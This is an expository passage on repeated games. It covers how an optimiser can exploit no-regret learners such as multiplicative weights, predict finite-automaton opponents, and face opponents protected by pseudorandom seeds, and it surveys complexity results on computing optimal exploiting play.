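Assos and colleagues give a condition under which an optimiser can gain this way against multiplicative weights. The learner must have at least two best responses to some max-min strategy $x$, and $x$ must use some action against which those two responses give different payoffs. By playing that action more often than $x$ does and then less often, the optimiser can make the learner favour first one response and then the other.

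The earlier game in which the optimiser can pass or gamble fails this condition, because passing is the optimiser's only max-min strategy and gives the same payoff whatever the learner does. Every gamble makes the learner more cautious, and passing never makes it less cautious. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first three gambles have average payoffs of 4, 1.7 and 0.2, and a fourth would lose on average, however long the game lasts.

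When the condition holds, the optimiser splits $x$ into two strategies $x'$ and $x''$ whose average is $x$. Strategy $x'$ does better than $x''$ against the first of the two responses and worse against the second. The optimiser plays $x'$ in odd rounds and $x''$ in even rounds. In matching pennies, $x'$ can be heads and $x''$ tails.

To see the gain, let $u_j$ be the payoff of $x'$ against the learner's action $j$, and let $y$ and $y^+$ be the learner's mixed strategies in the first and second rounds of a pair. Since $x$ earns at least the value $V$ against every action, $x''$ earns at least $2V - u_j$ against action $j$. The two rounds together therefore earn at least

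$$2V + \sum_j u_j y_j - \sum_j u_j y^+_j .$$

After seeing $x'$, the learner moves probability away from the actions against which $x'$ does well, so the second sum is smaller than the first. Under multiplicative weights, $y^+_j$ is proportional to $y_j e^{-\eta u_j}$, and the difference between the sums is exactly

$$\int_0^{\eta} \mathrm{Var}_r(u)\,dr ,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_r(u)$ is the variance of $u_j$ when the probability of $j$ is proportional to $y_j e^{-r u_j}$. In matching pennies $u_j$ is $1$ or $-1$, and the integral is $\tanh\eta$.

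In general, the variance can't shrink towards zero. At the start of each pair of rounds, the optimiser's past play averages exactly $x$, so the two best responses tie for the learner's highest total and the learner plays each with probability at least $1/m$. The optimiser therefore earns at least $2V$ plus $\eta$ times a constant that depends on the game from each pair, and the surplus is at least of order $\eta T$.

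Because of the same variance, the best plan in rounds can beat the continuous-time optimum by at most $\eta T/2$. Any plan for ordinary rounds can be played in continuous time by holding each move for one unit of time. The learner adapts within each unit, so the optimiser's payoff falls at a rate of $\eta$ times a variance. This rate is at most $\eta$ if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so a learner that keeps its strategy fixed for the whole round loses at most $\eta/2$ more in that round than one that adapts. Over 10,000 rounds of matching pennies with $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is 500, just above the 498 from alternating.

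In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend the lower bound to other follow-the-regularised-leader rules, provided that the step size is small enough. They also give a recipe for the split. If $p$ is the largest probability in $x$ and $\ell$ is the action that has it, then

$$x' = (1-p)\,x + p\,e_\ell, \qquad x'' = (1+p)\,x - p\,e_\ell ,$$

where $e_\ell$ means playing $\ell$ for certain. In matching pennies this gives a 75% chance of heads in one round and 25% in the next. It earns only about a quarter as much as showing heads and tails outright, because the gain grows with the square of the tilt. Pure actions can also achieve a surplus of order $\eta T$ in larger games, up to rounding losses, as Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*.

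### Random games

Most games drawn at random meet the condition. In a game with no equilibrium in single actions, the learner's equilibrium strategy mixes at least two actions, and all of them are best responses to the optimiser's max-min strategy. When payoffs are independent random numbers, no two are equal, so those actions differ against everything the optimiser uses. The condition can therefore fail only if the game has an equilibrium in single actions. For an $n$ by $m$ game the probability of that is

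$$\frac{n!\,m!}{(n+m-1)!},$$

and these are the games, fairly common with three actions each but very rare with ten, in which the learner has one safe action that it could play forever.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also give a formula for the guaranteed gain, $\eta T / (2M(nm)^6)$, where $M$ bounds the curvature of the learner's penalty. It holds when no two payoffs in the same row are nearly equal, which excludes at most a further fraction $1/(nm)$ of games. The formula shows that the gain grows in proportion to $\eta T$, but its value is too small to be useful for estimating the gain's size, since $(nm)^6$ is $10^{12}$ in a ten-by-ten game.

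### Rock-paper-scissors

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis simulated 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against the same three kinds of learner as in their tests of a fixed strategy, with step sizes from 0.01 to 1. The optimiser alternated between the mixes $(5/9, 2/9, 2/9)$ and $(1/9, 4/9, 4/9)$, which average to the even mix. Always playing the even mix earns nothing in this game, but the alternating optimiser had a positive surplus against all three learners.

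The Euclidean learner lost the most to alternating moves, although at equal step sizes it had lost the least to a fixed strategy. Near the even mix in this game, its probabilities move three times as far as those of multiplicative weights after the same change in totals. By the learners' formulas, with $\eta = 1$ the optimiser gains about 11 points over the 100 rounds against the Euclidean learner and 3.6 against multiplicative weights. With $\eta = 0.1$, it gains about 0.4 against multiplicative weights.

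These gains are small partly because the two mixes are so alike. An optimiser does much better by repeating rock, scissors, paper, playing each move with certainty. After rock, the learner puts the most weight on paper, which scissors beats. After rock and scissors, it puts the most weight on rock, which paper beats. After paper, the learner's totals for the three moves are equal again. Against multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.1$, this cycle gains about 338 points over 10,000 rounds, compared with 37 from alternating the two mixes.

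In the other two games from those tests, the learner has bad actions, so a fixed max-min strategy already earned a surplus. Alternating increased that surplus, and the increase was greatest when the step size was large.

When learners saw only the payoff of the action they had played, the median surplus from alternating stayed near zero at every step size over 5,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. For small step sizes the test was too weak to show anything. At $\eta = 0.014$ a fully informed learner would lose about 3 points to these mixes, while luck alone typically moves a single run's total by nearly 60. At $\eta = 1$ the loss would be about 180, which should have been visible, so the learner's noisy information probably does reduce the gain there. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis lean towards thinking that the gain survives on average and that noise hides it, but leave the question open.

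### The learner's choice of step size

A fixed max-min strategy earns more against a learner with a small step size, by the inverse-rate law, and alternating earns more against one with a large step size. Both gains are available in this game, which is matching pennies with two extra actions for the learner:

| | Learner: 1 | Learner: 2 | Learner: 3 | Learner: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser: 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
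| Optimiser: 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The value is 0, and the learner's last two actions each cost it 1 a round on average against an optimiser that alternates. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that uses multiplicative weights loses the following amounts to that optimiser:

| Step size | Loss from slow learning | Loss from overreaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3,799 | 0.5 | 3,799 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 5 | 698 |
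| 0.01 | 69 | 50 | 119 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 498 | 505 |
| 1 | 1 | 3,808 | 3,809 |

A learner with a tiny step size still plays its bad actions thousands of rounds into the game. A large step size makes it drop them almost at once, but it then shifts its play sharply in response to every move the optimiser makes.

Unless the step size is extreme, the learner's total loss is close to $\ln(2)/\eta + \eta T/2$. This is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln 2/T}$, or about $1.18/\sqrt T$, where the two terms are equal and add up to about $1.18\sqrt T$. For 10,000 rounds, the best step size is about 0.0118 and the loss is about 118. With the best step size for a game 100 times as long, the total loss is ten times as large, but the loss per round falls from 0.012 to 0.0012.

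The two losses match the two terms of the regret bound $A/\eta + B\eta T$, and an optimiser can gain either one, up to constants that depend on the game. A regret of order $\sqrt T$ is therefore a realistic estimate of what the learner should expect to lose to such an opponent, rather than just a pessimistic bound.

The learner faces this dilemma only because it doesn't know the game. If it knew the payoffs, it could play a safe strategy from the first round. A step size near zero would be fine in plain matching pennies, where the learner's starting mix is already safe, but disastrous in the game with two extra actions. Reducing the step size over time doesn't stop the alternating optimiser from gaining either. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that, under suitable conditions, it still earns an amount of the order of the sum of the step sizes, which for $1/\sqrt t$ is again of order $\sqrt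 T$.

### Exact optimal play with two actions each

Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, found the optimiser's best plan against multiplicative weights when each player has two actions and neither player has an action that is always better. The learner's mix then depends only on the gap between the totals for its two actions. They draw each possible gap in each round as a point, and each move by the optimiser as a line to a point in the next round, with the payoff as the line's length. The best plan is the longest path through this graph.

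One of their examples has these payoffs to the optimiser:

| | Learner: 1 | Learner: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser: 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Optimiser: 2 | 0 | 3 |

The game's value is 0.6. The optimiser's max-min strategy plays action 1 with probability 0.6, and the learner's safe strategy plays action 1 with probability 0.8. The game lasts 700 rounds and the learner's step size is about 0.089.

An optimiser that takes the best payoff in each round first plays action 2 six times, which pushes the learner from 50% to just over 80% on its first action. The players then repeat a five-round cycle in which the optimiser plays action 1 three times and action 2 twice. These are the optimiser's max-min frequencies, but it earns 0.642 a round in the cycle because it plays each action when the learner's mix favours it.

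The best plan uses a cycle of the same length and frequencies, except in a short stretch at the end. The length depends on how far each of the optimiser's actions moves the gap. Here action 1 moves it by 2 and action 2 moves it by 3 the other way, so the gap returns to its starting point after three plays of action 1 and two of action 2. In matching pennies both actions move the gap by 2, and the cycle has two rounds. The argument requires rational payoffs, since otherwise the gap may never return exactly.

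The two plans differ in where they hold the learner. Guo and Mu prove that the best plan keeps the gap near zero, so the learner stays close to an even mix instead of settling near its safe strategy. In the example, this cycle earns about 0.667 a round. The learner reacts most strongly when its two actions are equally likely. When it plays one action 80% of the time, it reacts only about 64% as strongly to the same move.

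The optimiser can still collect the gain from the learner's poor starting mix, and it can wait to do so. Because of path independence, moving the learner from an even mix to its safe strategy is worth about the same whenever the optimiser does it, so the best plan leaves this until the last few rounds. Over the 700 rounds, the best plan earns about 49 more than the value of the game, while taking the best payoff each round earns about 32 more.

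## Opponents limited by memory or computing time

Sometimes the optimiser knows only that the opponent is a small program, with little memory or little computing time, and must work out from the moves which program it faces. In matching pennies this takes few rounds, but it can require an enormous amount of computing, and an opponent can rely on that difficulty for protection.

### Identifying a two-state automaton

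A finite automaton that plays a repeated game consists of a set of states, a starting state, an action for each state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the other player's last action. Its size is the number of states. Even a modest memory takes many states. In Liu and Halpern's game with four sites, a poacher that remembers ten past events has 4,004 possible states.

Suppose the optimiser knows that its opponent in matching pennies is a two-state automaton, but not which one. Each state plays heads or tails, which gives four combinations. Each state also needs a next state for each of the optimiser's two moves, so there are four transitions with two possible targets each, or 16 combinations. If the automaton always starts in state 1, there are $4 \times 16 = 64$ candidates.

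The optimiser can predict by majority vote among the remaining candidates, the method described earlier for an optimiser who doesn't know the payoffs. Each lost round removes at least half of the candidates, so after 6 losses only one of the original 64 is left. The optimiser therefore loses at most 6 rounds, however long the game lasts, and its surplus is at least $T - 12$.

In the following game, the opponent shows the same side again after a win and the other side after a loss. The optimiser shows heads when the vote is tied.

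| Round | Candidates left | Votes for heads | Votes for tails | Optimiser shows | Opponent shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32 | 32 | heads | heads |
| 2 | 32 | 24 | 8 | heads | tails |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | heads | tails |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | tails | tails |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | heads | heads |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | tails | tails |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | heads | heads |

The optimiser wins every round from the fourth onwards, although it can never rule out either of the last two candidates. These differ only in what the opponent does after winning with heads, and the opponent never wins again.

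The bound of six is loose because many of the 64 automata behave identically. For example, the 16 that show heads in both states all play heads forever. The 64 automata contain only 26 different strategies, and a majority vote among those loses at most four rounds.

There are $2^n n^{2n}$ candidate automata with $n$ states, so the optimiser loses at most $n + 2n\log_2 n$ rounds. For ten states that is 76 rounds, but the optimiser would have to run about $10^{23}$ candidates to take the vote. The bound seems to be of the right order. According to *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, an optimiser with unlimited memory can effectively predict an $n$-state automaton when the game is much longer than $n\log n$ rounds. There is also a conjecture that in much shorter games, a player who picks its $n$-state automaton at random can hold the optimiser to about the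 value of the game.

### How large the optimiser's own automaton must be

Economists began to study automata as players in the 1980s, mostly to explain cooperation. Ben-Porath credits Robert Aumann with the idea of using automata to tell simple strategies from complicated ones. Abraham Neyman applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He showed that limits on automaton size can sustain cooperation even when both players know how many rounds remain. Ariel Rubinstein studied players who prefer the smallest automaton that gets the same payoff, and found that this preference rules out many equilibria of the infinitely repeated game. Ehud Kalai surveyed the early work in *Bounded Rationality and Strategic Complexity in Repeated Games* (1990).

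Ben-Porath asked how much larger than its opponent an optimiser must be to gain anything in a zero-sum game. If the optimiser knows which automaton it faces, it needs no size advantage in matching pennies, because it can run a copy of that automaton to predict each move. In Ben-Porath's model, the optimiser knows only the opponent's size. Both players choose their automata before the game, possibly at random, and the payoff is the long-run average per round.

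Let the opponent have $n$ states and the optimiser $Q(n)$. Ben-Porath proves two things:

- If $\ln Q(n)/n$ tends to zero, the optimiser's payoff tends to the value of the game as $n$ grows. An optimiser with $n^{100}$ states therefore gains nothing in the limit.
- If $Q(n)$ is at least $e^{cn\ln n}$, for a constant $c$ that depends on the game, the optimiser earns at least as much as if it saw every move in advance. In matching pennies that is a penny a round.

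In the first case, the opponent draws $n$ moves at random from a safe strategy and builds an automaton that repeats them in order, whatever the optimiser does. The optimiser's automaton starts each repetition in one of its $Q(n)$ states. From any given state, the chance that its average payoff over the next $n$ rounds is clearly above the value shrinks exponentially with $n$. If $Q(n)$ grows more slowly than any exponential, the sum of these chances over all the states still tends to zero as $n$ grows. The opponent's sequence is then very likely to keep the optimiser's average payoff from being clearly above the value from every starting state, and so in every repetition.

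For example, if the opponent in matching pennies has 10,000 states and the optimiser has a billion, the chance that the optimiser averages more than 0.08 pennies a round is below 1 in 50,000, by a standard bound on coin flips.

For the second case, Ben-Porath builds an automaton for the optimiser that goes through a list of all $n$-state automata. It assumes that its opponent is the first one and plays the best reply until the opponent makes a move that this automaton would not make, then goes on to the next. In matching pennies, $n^{2n+2}\,2^n$ states are enough.

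*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) shows that most of this list is unnecessary. Odds and evens is another name for matching pennies. If the optimiser wins every round, the opponent never has to respond to a win of its own, so only the path that it follows while losing matters. For an opponent with $n$ states, there are at most $n2^{n+1}$ such paths. For ten states that is 20,480, compared with about $10^{24}$ automata when the starting state is also unknown.

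Makarov's automaton tries these paths one after another. After a wrong guess, the opponent's state is unknown, so the automaton has to try each path many times. He proves that if it tries them in a random order, there is a positive chance that it beats every $n$-state automaton in all but finitely many rounds, so some order must work. The number of states in the resulting automaton is $2^n$ times a polynomial in $n$. No automaton can do this with fewer than about $2^n$ states, because the opponent can repeat any of about $2^n/n$ different patterns of length $n$, and the optimiser needs a separate cycle of at least $n$ states to beat each one. For other zero-sum games, Neyman and Spencer (2010), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, find that the optimiser can effectively see every move in advance once its size is near $a^n$ ($3^n$ in rock-paper-scissors), where $a$ is the smaller of the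 two players' numbers of actions.

A computer can have an exponential advantage in the number of states. A device with $b$ bits of memory can be in $2^b$ different states, so $2^n$ states take only $n$ bits. A laptop can record the 10,000-move sequence in the example above and then win every round. The optimiser needs exponentially many states because it has to store the opponent's sequence in working memory, while the opponent doesn't because the sequence is built into its program.

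Ben-Porath reports that Ehud Lehrer found a similar threshold for players who remember only the most recent rounds. Such a player can be hard to predict. Even if its next move depends only on its own last ten moves, it can play 1,024 moves before the pattern repeats.

### Predicting an automaton in reasonable time

Majority voting loses few rounds but needs far too much computation. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (Fortnow and Whang, 1994) gives a polynomial-time strategy for matching pennies that, after a polynomial number of rounds, wins every round against any deterministic finite automaton.

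The optimiser can't send the opponent back to its starting state, so it first needs a way to tell which state the opponent is in. It plays a fixed test sequence of moves and uses the opponent's replies to distinguish states. After each test, it plays the continuation that won the last time it saw the same replies, then adds one more move. If a continuation that used to win now loses, two different states must have given the same replies to the test. The optimiser then appends that continuation to the test, which tells the two states apart from then on.

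Each extension separates at least one new pair of states, so there are at most $n(n-1)/2$ extensions, each of at most $n^2+3n$ moves. When a winning continuation is $n^2+3n$ moves long, the opponent must have been going round a cycle, and the optimiser repeats that cycle forever. If it doesn't know $n$, it starts with $n=2$ and doubles its guess after every contradiction. Against a ten-state opponent, the test can grow to 5,850 moves, and the optimiser has to play it many times. The optimiser may lose far more rounds than majority voting's 76, but an ordinary computer can run this method.

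The method relies on the fact that, in matching pennies, an optimiser earns a penny for predicting the opponent's move whichever side it is, so the opponent can't reward or punish the optimiser. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that works like a combination lock. It defects until the other player happens to play a secret sequence of moves, and only then cooperates. With $n$ states, the secret can be $n-1$ moves long, and any strategy needs exponentially many rounds to open some of these locks.

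A zero-sum game can also contain a lock if one of the opponent's actions is worse for it than the others even when the optimiser predicts every move. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies has a third action that pays the optimiser 5 pennies whichever side the optimiser shows. A 20-state opponent could show heads until the optimiser plays a secret sequence of 19 moves, then use the third action. The optimiser soon learns to win a penny every round, but it may need about half a million rounds to find the sequence that earns it 5.

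*Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) studies games in which the optimiser must steer the opponent as well as predict it. In the paper's contract game, both players choose 0 or 1, and the optimiser scores only when both choose 1. Predicting a 0 earns nothing, so the optimiser must find moves that lead the opponent to a state where it plays 1. No efficient method works against a "combination lock", an opponent that plays 1 only after a long secret sequence of moves, so an efficient method can succeed only when the optimiser can reach the useful states reasonably quickly.

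Randomness in the automaton makes the problem harder. Ahmadi and colleagues report that Freund and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm that can learn nearly optimal play against some kinds of automata that randomise. Freund and colleagues also showed that if the automaton moves between its states at random, finding a nearly optimal strategy is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The optimiser never knows for certain which state such an opponent is in, so it has to plan for every state that fits the moves so far.

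Fortnow and Whang describe a random automaton against which there is no best strategy in matching pennies. It shows heads at first. Each time the optimiser shows tails, the automaton moves with probability 1/2 to a state where it shows heads forever. If the optimiser shows heads before that has happened, the automaton goes instead to a part of its program where the optimiser averages 0. An optimiser that shows tails $k$ times and then heads forever has a long-run average of $1-2^{-k}$. Showing tails one more time before switching always improves this average, but an optimiser that shows tails forever loses every round.

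### Opponents with limited computing time

A finite automaton is a weak model of a modern opponent, which may be a computer with plenty of memory but limited time. Fortnow and Whang also consider opponents that run any deterministic polynomial-time program. In matching pennies, the optimiser can go through a list of all such programs, playing as if it faces the first until it loses a round, then the second, and so on. The opponent's program is somewhere on the list, so the optimiser loses only finitely many rounds.

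The optimiser could lose an astronomical number of rounds, because the right program may be very far down the list. It loses far fewer if it follows a majority vote among the candidate programs. If the opponent's program is at most 1,000 bits long and keeps to a known time limit, there are fewer than $2^{1001}$ candidates, and the optimiser loses at most 1,000 rounds. No computer could ever count that many votes, though, so the difficulty lies almost entirely in the computing, not in how little the optimiser knows about the opponent.

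The guarantee doesn't extend to every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Fortnow and Whang construct a polynomial-time opponent against which it is possible to earn 4 a round, but no computer program can average more than 2.5. The opponent punishes any player whose moves a program could have produced.

### Regret against an opponent who reacts

An optimiser that doesn't know which program it faces needs a way to judge its play. Regret can be misleading because it treats the opponent's actual moves as fixed, though the opponent might have responded differently to different play.

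Suppose the optimiser wins at matching pennies when the coins match, and the opponent always copies the optimiser's last move. An optimiser that flips a fair coin every round earns about 0. The opponent's moves are then about half heads and half tails, so always playing heads or always playing tails would have done little better against those same moves, and the optimiser's regret is close to zero. But if the optimiser had always played heads, it would have won every round after the first, because the opponent would have copied it. *Policy regret* measures the gap between the optimiser's payoff and what an alternative plan would have earned if the opponent had reacted to that plan. Here it is about $T$ over $T$ rounds. A no-regret rule therefore keeps a player from falling far below the value of the game, but doesn't make it good at exploiting an opponent who reacts.

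Merhav and colleagues introduced policy regret in 2002, and Arora and colleagues developed it in 2012 (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, 2026). Policy regret guarantees usually assume that the player's current loss depends only on its last $m$ actions. The copying opponent satisfies this with $m=2$, because the result of a round depends on the optimiser's last two moves. An optimiser facing such an opponent can repeat each action for a long block of rounds. The first few rounds of a block reflect the previous action, but the rest show how the opponent responds to the new one.

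Without some limit on the opponent's memory, no optimiser can guarantee low policy regret. Suppose one opponent shows heads forever if the optimiser's first move is heads, and otherwise flips a fair coin in every round. Another shows heads forever if the first move is tails, and otherwise flips coins. The optimiser must choose its first move before it can tell them apart, so it will choose wrongly against one of them. Against that opponent it averages 0 for the rest of the game, whereas the other first move would have let it win a penny a round.

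Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* that limiting an opponent's memory to recent rounds isn't enough to make low regret possible. An opponent who sees only the last round, including its own move, can keep showing tails because it showed tails the time before, so one early event can decide its play forever. They instead consider opponents who forget everything at regular intervals, such as a series of temporary employees whose access to patient records a hospital audits. An algorithm can then keep regret low, but no efficient algorithm can unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised solution.

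Liu and colleagues define a stricter measure, *repeated policy regret*, in which the alternative plan may react to past play and change over time. They prove that this regret can't stay small relative to $T$ unless the opponent and the alternative plan both have limited memory and the plan changes only a limited amount. Minimising it is also computationally difficult, because an early move affects all the later replies. Of their three methods, one assumes access to a solver for hard optimisation problems, another minimises a simpler approximation of the regret, and the third requires opponents who change their strategies slowly.

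The optimiser can also limit its losses if it is wrong about the opponent's memory. Powers and Shoham describe an algorithm that comes close to the best response against adaptive opponents with bounded memory and still guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent.

### A secret random seed

An opponent can protect itself with randomness, but it may not have enough random bits for a long game. Playing $n$ rounds of matching pennies perfectly takes $n$ independent coin flips. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) study the case where the opponent has only $s$ random bits, its *seed*, and the optimiser knows the opponent's program but not the seed.

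The optimiser can take a majority vote over all $2^s$ seeds. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the seeds that still fit the moves so far predict the more popular side. The optimiser earns $2p-1$ on average by showing that side, and the opponent's move gives it

$$b(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about the seed, on average. If the vote is tied, the optimiser earns nothing but learns one full bit. If the vote is unanimous, it learns nothing but wins for certain. In between, $2p-1+b(p)$ is always at least 1. The optimiser can't learn more than $s$ bits in total, so it earns at least $n-s$ over the game. Against a 128-bit seed in a game of 10,000 rounds, that is at least 9,872 pennies on average.

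Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extend this to every two-player zero-sum game. Suppose every safe strategy for the opponent has an entropy of at least $\beta > 0$ bits per round, but the opponent's randomness for all $n$ rounds has an entropy of at most $(1-\delta)\beta n$ bits, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. An optimiser with unlimited computing power then earns a fixed amount per round above the value of the game. In matching pennies $\beta$ is 1, and in rock-paper-scissors it is about 1.6.

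The majority vote over a 128-bit seed involves more than $10^{38}$ candidates. An opponent can rule out any practical shortcut by using a *cryptographic pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence of bits that no polynomial-time test can tell from true coin flips with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Budinich and Fortnow show that if the opponent plays such a sequence, then for every $k$, any polynomial-time optimiser earns an average of at most $1/n^k$ per round once the game is long enough.

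The proof turns a successful optimiser into a test that distinguishes the generator's output from true coin flips. If the optimiser earned more than $1/n^k$ a round on average, it would have to earn at least that much in some particular round. The test gives the optimiser a sequence of bits as the opponent's moves and checks whether it wins that round. With true coin flips it wins exactly half the time, but with the generator's output it would win noticeably more often. The definition of the generator rules out such a test.

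This does not contradict Fortnow and Whang's method for beating finite automata in polynomial time. A program with a 128-bit seed is also a finite automaton, but their method's running time is polynomial in the number of states, and a generator with 128 bits of internal memory can have $2^{128}$ states.

The same argument protects a learner that uses multiplicative weights and draws its moves with such a generator, as long as the seed stays secret. If an efficient optimiser earned noticeably more against the generator's draws than against truly random ones, one could again use its winnings to tell the two apart.

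Ordinary random-number generators don't give this protection. The Mersenne Twister, long the default in many programming languages, has 19,937 bits of internal state, and each output bit is the sum modulo 2 of some of those bits. If the opponent takes each coin flip from one output bit, an optimiser can watch about 20,000 flips, solve a system of linear equations for the state, and win every round after that.

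Cryptographic generators exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but proving it would also prove that P differs from NP. Hubáček and colleagues prove that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient optimiser can beat the value against any efficient opponent whose seed grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The result covers zero-sum games in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives.

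The proof uses an algorithm by Naor and Rothblum that learns to predict the opponent from its past moves. The optimiser plays its max-min strategy until the algorithm can predict the opponent reliably, then plays the best response to that prediction. This guarantees a gain in only one round, so the average gain shrinks like $1/n$. Hubáček and colleagues left open whether an efficient optimiser could gain a fixed amount every round, even in matching pennies.

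An opponent with more computing time than the optimiser can use an even shorter seed. Under a somewhat stronger assumption about which problems are hard, Budinich and Fortnow show that the seed's length need only grow in proportion to $\log n$. A polynomial-time program could try every seed of that length, so the opponent prevents this by choosing a generator that takes longer to run than the optimiser's time limit allows.

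## How hard the best exploiting play is to compute

An optimiser with two actions can play 100 rounds in $2^{100}$ ways, about $10^{30}$. It can avoid comparing them one by one, because most learning rules depend on the past only through a few numbers. Follow-the-leader and multiplicative weights use only the total payoff that each of the learner's actions would have earned so far. Each move by the optimiser changes those totals by known amounts, and the totals determine the learner's next mixed strategy. Planning against a known learner is therefore a control problem in which the totals are the state, the optimiser's moves change the state, and the payoff of each move depends on the current state.

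In a long zero-sum game against a no-regret rule, simple methods do nearly as well as the best plan. Against follow-the-leader, or in games that aren't zero-sum, finding a near-optimal plan can be NP-hard.

### Where the optimiser can steer the learner

Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, ask how far this control reaches. Their learner uses a follow-the-regularised-leader rule in continuous time, and they consider only mixed strategies that use all of its actions. The optimiser can move the learner from any of these strategies to any other exactly when two conditions hold:

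- Some mixed strategy that uses all of the optimiser's actions gives every one of the learner's actions the same payoff.
- The optimiser's moves can change the gaps between the learner's totals independently. With $m$ learner actions there are $m-1$ such gaps, so the matrix of changes must have rank $m-1$.

If no such mixed strategy exists, some weighted sum of the gaps can move in only one direction, so the optimiser can't undo every change it makes. Together, the conditions require the optimiser to have at least as many actions as the learner.

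Matching pennies meets both conditions. The game in which the optimiser can pass or gamble doesn't, because only passing all the time makes the learner indifferent. Matching pennies with two extra learner actions doesn't meet both either. The learner loses 1 a round with its third action, while the payoffs of its first two actions average 0. So under multiplicative weights, the probability of the third action is at most $e^{-\eta t}/2$ after time $t$, whatever the optimiser does.

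Being able to steer the learner doesn't guarantee a profit. In continuous-time matching pennies, the optimiser can steer the learner anywhere, but its total payoff depends only on where the learner starts and ends, so it earns nothing by steering the learner away and back again.

### Greedy play in zero-sum games

A *greedy* optimiser plays a best response to the learner's current mixed strategy in every round, without planning ahead. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that in a zero-sum game, the payoff from greedy play is within the learner's regret of the payoff from the best possible plan, even if that plan can use mixed strategies.

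By the minimax theorem, a best response to any mixed strategy earns at least the game's value $V$, so greedy play earns at least $TV$ over $T$ rounds. No plan can earn more than $TV$ plus the learner's regret. Greedy play therefore falls short of the best plan by at most the regret.

Greedy play also takes little computation. In each round, the optimiser simulates the learner and picks the action with the highest expected payoff against the learner's mixed strategy. Approximate probabilities are enough. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and each simulated strategy is accurate to within $1/(2T)$, the optimiser loses at most one point to these errors over all $T$ rounds.

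This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the same proof covers an optimiser who repeats its max-min strategy, which also earns at least $TV$. The surplus over $TV$ is never larger than the regret, so a plan can come within the regret of the best one and still have no surplus. Greedy play often does better than this minimum. In matching pennies it alternates heads and tails, which is the best plan, and in Guo and Mu's 700-round example it collected about 32 of the 49 points available above the value.

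Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also turn a max-min strategy into a schedule of pure actions that collects the gain from alternating moves. The learner's mixed strategy must stay in a range where it still reacts, so matching only the final count of each action isn't enough. Their schedule keeps every action's count within one of its target after every round. For example, if the max-min strategy plays an action a third of the time, the schedule includes it 3 or 4 times in the first 10 rounds.

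They construct such a schedule by first drawing one at random, in a way that gives each action its correct probability in every round. The average surplus over all draws is at least

$$\frac{\eta T}{4K}\,\sigma^2$$

minus an amount that doesn't grow with $T$. Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared difference between the payoffs of two of the learner's best responses, and $K$ bounds the curvature of the learner's penalty. Some schedule must do at least as well as the average, and a step-by-step procedure finds one in polynomial time. In matching pennies with $\eta = 0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, the formula guarantees about 47 pennies, close to the 50 that the best plan earns. In larger games the guarantee can fall much further short of the best plan.

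### Small games and short memories

A planner can find the exact optimum when the game or the learner's memory is small. Ahmadi and colleagues give methods for count-based learners, whose next move depends only on how often the optimiser has played each action. These methods work in any game, zero-sum or not.

Let $W(c)$ be the highest total payoff the optimiser can have earned if its past moves have the counts $c = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$. The last of those moves was some action $i$, so

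$$W(c) = \max_{i:\,c_i \ge 1}\Big[W(c - e_i) + \text{payoff of } i \text{ against } f(c - e_i)\Big],$$

where $e_i$ stands for one play of action $i$ and $f$ is the learner's rule. The optimiser fills in a table of these values, starting from single moves, and then reads the best plan backwards from the largest entry for $T$ rounds. With two actions and 100 rounds, the table has about 5,000 entries, compared with $10^{30}$ sequences.

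The running time is of order $n^2 m T^n$, where $n$ is the number of optimiser actions, $m$ is the number of learner actions and $T$ is the number of rounds. It grows polynomially with $T$ but exponentially with $n$. With ten optimiser actions and 100 rounds, the table has about $5 \times 10^{13}$ entries.

If the learner remembers only the optimiser's last few moves, those moves are the whole state. Munoz de Cote and Jennings' learner, who remembers two rounds, has four possible memories:

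| Optimiser's last two moves | Learner plays | Payoff if optimiser plays 1 | Payoff if optimiser plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

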